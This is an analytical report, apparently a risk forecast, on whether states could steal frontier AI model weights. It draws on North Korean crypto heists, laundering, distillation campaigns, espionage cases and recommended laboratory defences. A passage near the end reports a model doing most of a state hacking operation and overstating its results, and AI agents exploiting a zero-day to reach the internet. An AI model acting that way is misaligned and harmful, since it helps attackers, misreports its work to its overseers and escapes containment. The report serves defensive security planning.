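A state that can steal something may still have little reason to do it. North Korea's reason for robbing exchanges is obvious, but it gains less than it steals, because other companies freeze some of the coins and launderers take a share of the rest. Weights are harder to value because they have no market price and their worth to a thief depends on what else the thief has.

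### How stolen coins become spendable

The thieves first have to get rid of any token that a company can cancel. Much of the Binance haul was in the stablecoins USDT and USDC, which are tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. Their issuers, Tether and Circle, can block the tokens at any address. White (2026) explains in *It's always North Korea* that an issuer can sometimes also destroy the blocked tokens and create new ones for the victim.

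Speed therefore matters to both the thieves and those trying to stop them. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze stolen tokens on Ethereum 37 minutes after they arrived, and that Circle blocked $823 million before the thieves had exchanged any of it. Together the two companies froze about $2.4 billion within roughly an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). Ether and bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them, and Greig quotes the FBI as saying that the thieves converted most of what they still had into ether.

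They also moved the money between blockchains and through thousands of temporary wallets, which forces investigators to follow it across several ledgers. In the first few days the money reached a new wallet every 25 seconds, and Elliptic thought a program was making the transfers under human supervision. By 20 November Elliptic had counted more than 27,000 wallets, 16 blockchains and 90,000 transactions. Some of the money ended up in bitcoin because, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers* (2026), no central authority can freeze it and it is easy to sell. Some of that bitcoin then went through services that combine many people's payments, which makes it hard for outsiders to match senders with recipients.

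The last step happens mostly off the blockchain, where brokers accept the coins and pay out ordinary currency. White also mentions exchanges that barely check their customers' identities, people who pass such checks for the thieves, and banks in countries with looser rules.

### The Chinese launderers

Chinese criminal networks, rather than North Koreans, seem to do much of this work. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, spent months posing as a customer of one such network. He concluded that it had laundered over $1 billion for North Korea, including a significant part of the Bybit money, according to *A Chinese Network Laundered More Than $1 Billion* (Daodu, 2026). He compared the operators' private messages with the public ledger and found that the times and amounts of the transfers matched. He gave his findings to the police, who had announced no charges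 by early October 2026.

Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually passes its coins to Chinese launderers at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the coins will be frozen. People watching the blockchain may believe they are following North Korean hackers when they are following the launderers.

If Barnhart is right, freezes that come after the sale cost North Korea nothing on that theft. They could still lower the price it gets for what it steals next, because launderers who lose money will want a larger discount. The Binance money does not fit his account perfectly, because the 18,270 bitcoin that the thieves took directly from the exchange had not moved by 20 November. North Korea may still have held them, or a buyer may have taken over the keys and decided to wait. The ledger cannot show which,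 because it records transfers between addresses and not who holds the keys.

### What was left of the Binance money

Binance lost about $6.34 billion. By 20 November companies and governments had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent, leaving the thieves about $3.5 billion before laundering costs.

Other counts put the theft at $6.43 billion (Elliptic) and $6.36 billion (TRM Labs). EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) notes that TRM's figure falls to $6.23 billion at prices from shortly after the theft. Estimates of the amount frozen range from nearly $2.7 billion, in TRM Labs' count of 30 October, to "over $2.9 billion" in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), which includes money already returned. Depending on which estimates are used,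 the thieves were left with between $3.3 billion and $3.7 billion.

Freezing stolen money does not by itself return it to the victim. The Justice Department has asked a court to confiscate more than $1.1 billion, and in such cases a judge decides who has a valid claim, according to the Associated Press's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). Other coins may stay locked at addresses that neither Binance nor the thieves can use. White therefore expects Binance to lose more than North Korea gains. The thieves' gain is the relevant figure for estimating their motive.

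The $3.5 billion is also a valuation, and the thieves do not have that much cash. By 20 November, Elliptic had found few signs that anyone had turned the coins into spendable currency. The coins can lose value while the thieves wait. The Korea Daily valued the unmoved bitcoin at $1.42 billion on 2 November. Elliptic's valuation of some other stolen coins later that month implies a price of about $64,500 per bitcoin, which would make the same 18,270 coins worth $1.18 billion.

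There is little public evidence on launderers' fees. ZachXBT accepted a loss of 5 per cent on each transaction, but he was a small customer whose coins had no visible connection to a famous theft. A network handling the Binance money would presumably charge more. The table shows how much of the money from the Binance and Bybit thefts would remain after different total charges. Only the 5 per cent figure has any basis in evidence, and a thief might pay it more than once.

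| | Bybit, 2025 | Binance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | nearly $1.5 billion | $6.34 billion |
| Share frozen or intercepted | about 4 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Left before laundering costs | $1.4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Left if launderers take 5 per cent | $1.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Left if they take 20 per cent | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Left if they take 40 per cent | $0.8 billion | $2.1 billion |

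Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in April 2025 that about 4 per cent of the stolen money was frozen, 28 per cent had become untraceable and investigators could still follow the rest. The Record's *North Korea’s Lazarus hackers behind $1.4 billion crypto theft from Bybit* describes the thieves laundering the money within days of the theft.

The difference between the two thefts comes mostly from what the wallets held. Bybit lost ether and related tokens, while Binance also lost stablecoins. Apart from the $2.4 billion that Tether and Circle froze, other freezes cover only about 11 per cent of the remaining Binance money. A thief who avoided stablecoins, or exchanged them faster, could expect to keep most of the haul, as the Bybit thieves did.

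A very large theft may also be harder to launder. The network ZachXBT investigated had handled a little over $1 billion in total, and the Binance thieves had more than three times as much to sell. A forecaster should not assume a theft four times as large brings in four times as much usable money. Before laundering costs, Binance yielded about two and a half times as much as Bybit.

### Where the money goes

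US officials said in 2023 that cybercrime paid for about half of North Korea's ballistic missile programme, as White recalls. They do not seem to have published the calculation behind that figure. It is also hard to tell what any particular theft paid for, because stolen money can cover ordinary spending and free other funds for missiles.

White quotes the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's finding that North Korea used stablecoins to buy and sell military equipment and raw materials such as copper, which is used to make munitions. Nobody had to turn the coins into dollars first in those deals, so the lack of visible cashing out is only weak evidence that the thieves have gained nothing.

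The thefts therefore serve a purpose that North Korea's leaders value highly, and the hackers can measure their success in dollars. Stealing model weights would have to compete with these thefts for the hackers' time. Four motives for taking weights seem plausible: to use the model, to develop other models faster, to sell the weights, or to extort money from their owner.

### Using the model

The most direct benefit of stealing a model's weights is being able to use the model. A state could use it to write malware, search software for flaws or analyse intelligence, and the developer could not see the queries or cut off access.

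Genians found evidence that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up tools for running AI models on its own computers, which suggests that at least one such group wants AI it controls. OpenAI has also closed accounts whose users behaved like North Korean IT workers, and a stolen model would remove the risk of losing access in this way. But the hackers do not need to steal weights to get these benefits, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. The gain from a theft is therefore only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one.

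The thief would also need chips. An Nvidia H200, a processor often used to run large models, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding a three-terabyte model would take at least 22 of them, and serving many users at once would take far more. US export rules forbid the sale of such chips to North Korea, but a few dozen is a small enough number to smuggle. A team of hackers could therefore get much of the benefit with modest equipment. A state that wanted to offer the model to its whole economy would need data centres and engineers to run them.

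A stolen model keeps its abilities, so if it can find a certain kind of software flaw today, it can still find that kind next year. But its advantage over free models shrinks as they improve. If a free model catches up after eight months and the thief needs two months to get the stolen one running, the thief has six months of advantage. That would be plenty for some purposes, since a single good intrusion may need only weeks, but it is a poor basis for a long-term programme.

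### A shortcut in development

A state with its own AI industry could use stolen weights to improve the models it trains. Its engineers could continue training the stolen model or use it to generate unlimited training examples for their own models. They could also study it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

The file, however, leaves out much of the developer's knowledge, including the training data, the failed experiments, and the sequence of steps that produced the final weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such techniques and know-how algorithmic insights. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every later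 model they trained.

Whether weights or training methods are more useful to steal therefore depends on the thief. North Korea lacks the chips, data and engineers to make much use of a training method, so it would probably gain more from weights. China has plenty of all three. Its companies could use stolen weights better than North Korea could, but they need them less because they already train their own strong models. They might gain more from a stolen method, which a laboratory that guards only its weights would leave exposed.

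Stolen weights quickly lose their value as a head start. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain each year. Developers have also increased the computing power they use for training about fivefold a year. Together, these gains increase effective computing power about fifteenfold a year, or nearly fourfold every six months. A company that built its plans on one stolen model would have an outdated model within a year, unless its own engineers could keep pace with other developers from that starting point.

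The calculation does not show how fast the weights' dollar value falls, because fifteen times the effective computing power does not make a model fifteen times as useful. It also assumes a single theft. An intruder who kept access and stole each new model would care much less about how quickly the last one became outdated.

### Selling the weights

If Barnhart is right about the launderers, North Korea already sells stolen property to Chinese buyers who can make better use of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise the similar possibility that a thief without the means to use stolen algorithmic insights could pass them to a better-equipped buyer. The same reasoning applies to weights, which a thief could sell without having chips or AI engineers, as long as the buyer had them.

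No confirmed sale of a frontier model's weights seems to be public, and stolen weights would be hard to sell. Few buyers have the equipment to run such a model, and those that do may fear sanctions or a dispute with the United States. A buyer would want to test the model before paying, and the seller could allow this by running the buyer's queries without handing over the weights. But the buyer could never be sure that the seller had not sold other copies, and if a copy appeared on the internet, the price would drop to nothing. The price would also fall each time a better model came out, so the seller would have to find a buyer within months.

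The likely price of stolen weights looks low beside what hackers can steal elsewhere. Training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, about 6 per cent of what the Binance thieves had left. The Associated Press also reports that the FBI has accused North Korea of taking $400 million in 18 months through FaceStealer, a scheme that used hijacked messaging accounts and deepfake videos. Newer models cost more to train, and a buyer who could not build an equivalent at any price might pay more than the training cost. Even so, hackers who only want money have better targets than an AI laboratory.

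Stealing weights to sell them is more plausible if the hackers were originally after something else. Hackers looking for cryptocurrency have already had malware running on an OpenAI system, apparently by accident. A group that got close to the weights this way would already have done most of the work of getting in, so even a modest price could make it worthwhile to finish the theft.

### Extorting the owner

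Extortion requires even less, because the thief only has to convince the owner that the copy is real. North Korean hackers have experience with extortion. US prosecutors accused Park Jin Hyok and his colleagues of it as well as theft, and in 2024 they charged another North Korean, Rim Jong Hyok, over ransomware attacks on American hospitals.

A laboratory would have good reasons to refuse to pay. It could not confirm that the thieves had deleted the file, so they might take the money and publish the weights anyway. US sanctions would also forbid it to pay North Korea, though the thieves could pose as ordinary criminals. However, publication could do great damage, because anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A laboratory might pay a large sum to reduce that risk even slightly.

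The commercial part of the threat weakens when the laboratory releases a better model, since customers will pay less for the old one. The danger to the public lasts longer, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so after its owner replaced it. Extortion would also reveal the theft to the victim, so a state that hoped to steal the next model would have to give up that chance for a single payment. Extortion therefore suits a thief who needs cash more than one who wants the technology.

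### A theft that made no money

A thief with any of these motives wants to gain something from the stolen property. But the attack on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, suggests that a state may want only to hurt the victim. On 18 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, hackers took about $90 million from the exchange and sent it to addresses containing insults to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

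The hackers probably destroyed the money by choosing these addresses. Software normally creates a private key first and then calculates the address from it, so the address looks random. To get an address containing a long message, someone would have to try keys until one produced it, and no existing computer could finish that search for a message of this length. The hackers almost certainly made up the addresses without having keys to them, in which case nobody can spend the coins.

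A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility and published Nobitex's source code the next day. It had claimed an attack on Iran's Bank Sepah the day before the Nobitex attack. A state was probably behind the operation. Israeli media have often linked the group to Israel, though the Israeli government has not confirmed a connection, and destroying $90 million would be strange for ordinary criminals.

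An estimate based on profit would have given this attack almost no chance of happening. The equivalent for an AI laboratory would be a state stealing weights to publish them, and so wiping out a rival country's lead or embarrassing a company that had promised to keep its models safe. Such a state would need no chips, engineers or buyer. It would want to act while the model was still ahead of its competitors, because publishing an outdated one would do much less harm. The record contains one prominent theft of this kind and dozens for money, so the probability of such an attack is likely small, but it should not be set at zero, particularly in wartime.

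### Distillation as a cheaper substitute

Companies can also get some of a rival model's abilities without breaking in, by distilling the model. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

The agencies allege that the firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the firms evaded regional restrictions through intermediaries and switched routes when one stopped working. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the firms' development strategy and conclude that the firms saved substantial time and money in training their models. They also judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of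 the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

There is reason not to rely on the advisory for details of who copied which model and when. Its main text names companies and models but does not show how the agencies identified the users behind the accounts. At least one passage has impossible dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The error does not undermine the general accusation, which American AI companies had already made.

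Distillation is cheap. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output is $15 per million tokens, so ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. This is less than a sixth of the maximum budget for an OC3 operation on RAND's scale, and about 1.5 per cent of the maximum for OC4. The copying firm still has to pay its engineers and train its own model, but it needs no hackers, and the usual penalty for getting caught is the loss of an account.

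Distillation may make the theft of weights less likely. If a company can get, say, 70 per cent of the benefit of a rival's model for a few hundred thousand dollars, a theft would add only the other 30 per cent, at a much higher cost and with the risk of sanctions or prosecution. This reasoning applies best to commercial firms and to models that anyone can pay to use. It applies less well to intelligence services, which might want the original model to look for its weaknesses or run it privately.

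The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. Six companies put great effort into copying American models and kept finding new routes when the old ones closed, which suggests that they valued what they were getting. They also have the engineers and computing power that a thief would need to exploit stolen weights. On this view, the companies want more than distillation can give them, because it cannot capture a whole model. Yet a company that breaks a supplier's terms of use will not necessarily steal weights or ask its government to steal them.

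The two readings are compatible. Distillation shows that demand exists and, for now, gives it a cheaper outlet than theft. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers they receive so that distillation is less useful. If these measures work, they will make stealing weights more attractive by comparison. A laboratory that tightened access to its models without better protecting its weights could therefore push some of its competitors, or the states behind them, towards theft.

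The incentive to steal would be greatest for a model that the laboratory did not sell. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so the main ways to get its abilities would be to steal the weights or gain secret access to the model. The unconfirmed report that a China-linked group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos would fit this pattern, but it is weak evidence. A rise in intrusions at laboratories after they restricted access to their models would be better evidence. Until such evidence appears, a forecaster could reasonably assume that distillation lowers the risk mainly for models on general sale.

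## Correcting the estimate for a different asset and a different state

A theft of weights would have the same four stages as a theft of money. The thieves have to get into the company, reach what they want, take it out and keep it. Thefts from banks and exchanges are good evidence about the first two stages, because AI laboratories employ similar engineers who use much the same software. These thefts are poor evidence about the last two stages, where some differences between weights and money help the thief and others help the laboratory.

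### Taking the weights out

Someone robbing an exchange needs to send very little data, because a payment order is a short message. The Binance hackers moved $4.3 billion in 19 minutes. A three-terabyte model would take almost seven hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, and nearly three days at a tenth of that speed. RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender because large transfers are easier to monitor or prevent.

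The extra time helps defenders only if someone is watching. The Binance hackers spent about eight weeks inside the company before the theft, easily long enough for a copy lasting several days. Large amounts of data have also been stolen before. Mercor lost four terabytes in 2026, and the hackers who attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 claimed to have taken 100 terabytes, though nobody has confirmed that figure.

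Another advantage for laboratories is that theft looks less like their normal traffic. An exchange pays customers all day, so a fraudulent payment can look like thousands of legitimate ones. A laboratory's customers send questions and receive answers, and never need the weights. RAND notes that even inside the company, most uses of the weights do not require anyone to read the whole file. A laboratory can therefore treat a large transfer to an unfamiliar destination as an emergency.

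A laboratory cannot put a model it sells into the equivalent of a cold wallet. Customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far the laboratory can isolate the machines that run it. In this respect the laboratory resembles an exchange that keeps all its money in hot wallets, although it can restrict what leaves its machines much more freely.

An interrupted theft is also worth less when the target is model weights. A thief who empties half a wallet has half the money, but half a weight file is nearly useless because a model needs all its layers to produce an answer. The Binance hackers had about two thirds of their haul after the first 19 minutes. A thief with two thirds of a model's weights would not have a working model, though they could try again if they still had access.

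All of this lowers the estimate, and the reduction could be large at a laboratory that watches its outgoing traffic closely.

### Noticing the theft and undoing it

The robbed exchanges noticed their losses within minutes or days, but the owner of copied weights might never know about the theft, as two members of the RAND team point out in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*.

This matters less for a single theft than for later ones. Binance noticed its theft almost at once and still lost most of the money. But a laboratory that does not know about an intruder will not change its credentials or warn other companies, so the intruder can stay and steal the next model. A state that worries about sanctions also has less to fear from a theft that nobody discovers. Both effects raise the estimate.

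The threat to weights is also greater because stolen weights can't be recovered. Companies and governments froze 45 per cent of the Binance money, and banks saved most of what the hackers tried to take through SWIFT. Nobody can freeze a copied file, and RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly. The thief keeps the whole copy, even if its value falls as better models appear.

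The table combines these differences, with an assumed 40 per cent chance that an operation reaches the system it needs at either kind of target. Only the 55 per cent comes from a real case. The last column gives the thief's expected share of the prize.

| Target | Chance of reaching the asset | Chance of getting it out | Share kept | Expected share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, with freezes as large as Binance's | 40% | 95% | 55% | 21% |
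| Laboratory that catches one copy in ten | 40% | 90% | 100% | 36% |
| Laboratory that catches half of all copies | 40% | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| Laboratory that catches nine copies in ten | 40% | 10% | 100% | 4% |

Weights could therefore be much easier or much harder to steal than money. Which is true depends mainly on how likely the laboratory is to catch a copy on its way out, and the thefts from exchanges provide almost no evidence about that.

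### The floor argument

The other correction is for the state behind the theft. North Korea is not the most capable cyber power, yet it has stolen billions of dollars from companies that spent heavily on security. A more capable state could do at least as much, so these thefts show the minimum a laboratory should expect from a country such as China or Russia.

The claim about North Korea's rank is very likely true. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British research institute, sorted 15 countries into three tiers of cyber power. It placed the United States alone in the first, China and Russia in the second, and North Korea in the third. The ranking is old and also considered factors such as each country's digital industry, so it may understate North Korea's skill at theft. But no public evidence suggests that North Korea has overtaken China or Russia in overall cyber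 capability.

The claim about what North Korea has done is also well supported but easy to overstate. Binance says it blocked 57 attempts before one succeeded. The thefts show that a persistent state can eventually control a well-funded company's most sensitive systems, but not that any single attempt would probably succeed or that the hackers could have taken several terabytes unnoticed.

The step from North Korea to other states is the weakest part of the argument, because it treats ability as a single scale. North Korean teams have been robbing cryptocurrency companies since at least 2017, and a stronger country may have nobody with that experience. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz et al., 2026) describes one of these teams, UNC1069, as "financially motivated" and active since at least 2018. These teams are specialised, but much of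 their expertise is in wallets, smart contracts and laundering, which someone stealing weights would not need. Posing as recruiters, stealing logins and tampering with software would be useful against a laboratory, so the difference in experience matters only if other states are worse at those techniques.

Ability is also different from intent. North Korea already faces heavy sanctions and has little trade to lose, while China would risk more if it were caught stealing a model. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) notes that American intelligence and defence officials have long warned of growing efforts by Beijing and others to obtain American intellectual property. That warning covers every industry, so it is weak evidence about weights. A forecaster should therefore use the floor only to estimate what would happen if a state tried, and estimate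 separately how likely it is to try.

The floor may also be far too low. Most of North Korea's thefts fit within RAND's OC3 class, and espionage cases provide more direct evidence of what stronger states can do.

### The stolen Microsoft key

The closest public precedent for a state stealing weights is perhaps the theft of a key from Microsoft by hackers linked to China. In May and June 2023 the hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts. It reports that the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, has been active since about 2000.

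Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Anyone with a copy could make valid tokens without a password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for company and government accounts too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had not done so.

Microsoft did not notice that someone had copied the key. The US State Department's security staff spotted unusual access to the department's email on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a detection rule they had written, which relied on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. By the time Microsoft cancelled the key, the hackers had downloaded about 60,000 State Department emails. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how they had obtained the key, but nine months later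 it still did not know how or when they had done so.

Microsoft's best guess is that the hackers stole the key in an earlier intrusion, though it has no specific evidence for this. The hackers had infected an Affirmed Networks engineer's computer before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without detecting the infection. In 2021 the hackers copied a login token from the computer and used it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer. If they took the key then, they had it for about 21 months before its first known use.

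This history is strong evidence that others besides North Korea have the relevant skills. The Bybit hackers also got into Safe's systems by copying a developer's login token. Google has linked Storm-0558 to the group that attacked Google and dozens of other companies in 2009. That group tried to find out which engineers worked on login software and where companies kept their keys, much as the Binance hackers looked for the engineers who ran the wallets. Storm-0558 was also persistent, and began sending deceptive emails to get back into the same mailboxes almost as soon as Microsoft cancelled the key.

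The most worrying part for a laboratory is how the theft was discovered. The hackers used the key on Microsoft's own servers, which left records that a customer could check. Someone running stolen weights on their own computers would leave the owner no such records.

The case has limits as a precedent. A key is tiny, so the theft provides no evidence about moving terabytes. The Board also concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked, so a state might have found a better-defended company much harder to rob.

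### Years inside telephone networks

State hackers who want information can stay in a network far longer than the thieves who robbed exchanges. Salt Typhoon, another group linked to China, broke into at least nine large American telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

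Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, found that the group had kept its access in one case for more than three years. The NSA and agencies from nine other countries described the wider campaign in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), and The Washington Times (2025) reports that they traced it back to at least 2021. Finding the hackers did not get rid of them quickly. In December 2024, about six months after the investigation began, officials said the hackers were still inside American networks, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). (Axios the news site has no connection with the software package of the same name.)

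Three years is about 18 times the median of two months for the North Korean thefts, but the comparison exaggerates the difference in patience, because a thief can leave once the money has moved, while a spy wants to keep listening. The three-year case is also the longest that Cisco Talos mentions. Still, it shows that a laboratory should consider that an intruder might remain for years.

The hackers mostly used simple methods. In all but one of the cases Cisco Talos investigated, they first got into Cisco equipment with stolen logins. In the other, they probably used a flaw known since 2018. The group also had rarer capabilities, including its own tool for intercepting traffic across several companies' equipment while hiding where the traffic went. A capable state therefore also seems to start with whatever easy method works, which makes North Korea's use of simple methods even weaker evidence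 that it has no better ones.

The telephone companies may have been unusually easy targets. Gallagher describes a report that the US government commissioned in 2022 and kept secret for four years. It warned that hackers could "readily" compromise national networks from anywhere in the world. A laboratory with better security could expect to find an intruder sooner.

Exposure does not seem to discourage such groups for long. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes research into a three-year operation by a third Chinese group. The group, whose targets included government, defence and critical infrastructure, built a new network for its attacks after US authorities acted against an earlier one.

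The floor argument also seems to hold for Russia. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers it linked to Russian intelligence had accessed its corporate email. It later found that they had also accessed some of its source code.

These cases justify a higher estimate for China than for North Korea. If Beijing made an AI laboratory a high-priority target, it would have perhaps a 98 per cent chance of being able to mount an OC4 operation and a 75 per cent chance for OC5, compared with 85 and 5 per cent for North Korea. All four figures are judgements about ability, not intent. China's OC5 figure is much less certain than its OC4 figure because OC5 requires expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, which none of these intrusions clearly demonstrates. It rests mainly on China's size, its long record of espionage and the likelihood that its best work remains secret.

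### The case of Linwei Ding

The courts now take a more cautious view of the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whose conviction looked for a few months in 2026 like proof of espionage for China against an AI company.

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material covered the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its large models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

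In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but left the trade-secret convictions in place. He ruled that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

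On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with a Chinese start-up investor. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

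A forecaster should therefore count this as a theft by an insider for his own business, not as a state operation. The sanctions do not change that, because the law behind them covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of trade secrets, whether or not a foreign government was involved.

After the ruling, the case is no longer evidence of a state's intent, but it still shows the danger from insiders. Ding was a feeble and disorganised thief, yet he copied secrets from Google for almost a year. A state that recruited an insider could plan the theft professionally. However, Ding took a few thousand pages of documents, which are far easier to upload unnoticed than a weight file.

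### Known intrusions at AI companies

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which republished a New York Times report. OpenAI's executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

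They may have been right, but no police force tested that belief at the time. The public learned of the theft 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people spoke to reporters. Other laboratories could have had similar intrusions that nobody has disclosed.

The compromise of the Axios software package is better documented. On 31 March 2026, two versions of the package contained malware for about three hours. Programmers normally download each of the affected product lines more than 80 million times a week, so even three hours gave the hackers many potential victims. Google's analysts attributed the attack to UNC1069 because the malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before and some of the servers overlapped with its earlier operations. Microsoft also blamed North Korean hackers, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*. The attribution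 is fairly strong because two companies with their own sources of data reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI's process for preparing Mac applications downloaded the malware. The company traced the problem to its own settings, which did not specify the exact version of a component or require a wait before accepting a new release, and then corrected them.

Six weeks later, OpenAI reported another incident in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Malware in a different free component had infected two employees' computers, and the attackers used this access to take a small number of credentials from the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI had been introducing stronger protections since the Axios incident, but those two computers did not have them yet. The company did not name a culprit and found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials.

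OpenAI says none of these intrusions came close to the weights. The second incident of 2026 matters more than its small scale suggests, because the Binance hackers also needed a stolen credential to deploy their program. OpenAI replaced its credentials quickly, whereas Binance did not know that the hackers had one. The incidents also show how long a known weakness can last, since OpenAI had already chosen the right protection but was still exposed while installing it.

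The three known intrusions at one company in little more than three years are a minimum. This count should not be used to rank laboratories, because a company that publishes its incidents will look less secure than one that does not.

### Attackers' use of AI

Most of the recorded thefts happened before AI could do much of a hacker's work, so they may understate what the same people could do today. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient by 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI, but that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

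Anthropic published the most detailed laboratory report in November 2025. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found logins that did not work. Anthropic could study this operation because the hackers used its service, but it would not see hackers who ran a model on their own computers.

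AI systems have improved since then. In 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a zero-day to reach the internet, before a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

AI's clearest effect is on the number of attempts an attacker can make. A company that stops 98 per cent of attacks has a 31 per cent chance of stopping all 58 of 58 independent attempts. If AI lets the attacker make 580 attempts for the same effort, the company needs to stop about 99.8 per cent of attacks to have the same chance of stopping them all.

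AI also makes some older evidence harder to interpret. In 2024, a group's use of a zero-day suggested that it had rare skills or plenty of money. As AI makes zero-days easier to find, their use will become a weaker sign that a large state programme is behind an attack.

Laboratories benefit too, since they can use their strongest models to search their own software for flaws before anyone outside has access to those models. But they have to find and fix the flaws across all their systems, and AI does not stop an employee from trusting a convincing recruiter.

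These changes probably matter more for North Korea than for China. North Korea may have enough people for an OC4 operation but too few with the right skills, and AI can do some of the skilled work. The estimated probability that it could mount such an operation could reasonably be raised from 85 to about 90 per cent. The estimate for China was already close to certainty, so the changes would mainly affect how many operations it could run at once.

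## Testing laboratory defences against the recorded operations

The recorded thefts provide a rough test of the defences that security specialists recommend for model weights. For each defence, we can consider which step of a theft it would have interrupted if the victim had installed it properly, and which steps it would have left open. This test tends to overstate how well the defences work, because hackers who find one route closed look for another, as they did at Binance after June. The thefts also test defences against intruders much better than defences against copying a very large file.

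### Login keys and short sessions

A hardware login key is a device that an employee plugs in or taps when logging in. It contains a secret that never leaves the device, and it responds only to the genuine website, so a thief who lures an employee to a fake login page gets nothing useful. RAND recommends these keys from SL2 upwards for anyone who works with the weights or with the code that protects them. It also recommends requiring the key again for every sensitive action, or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check.

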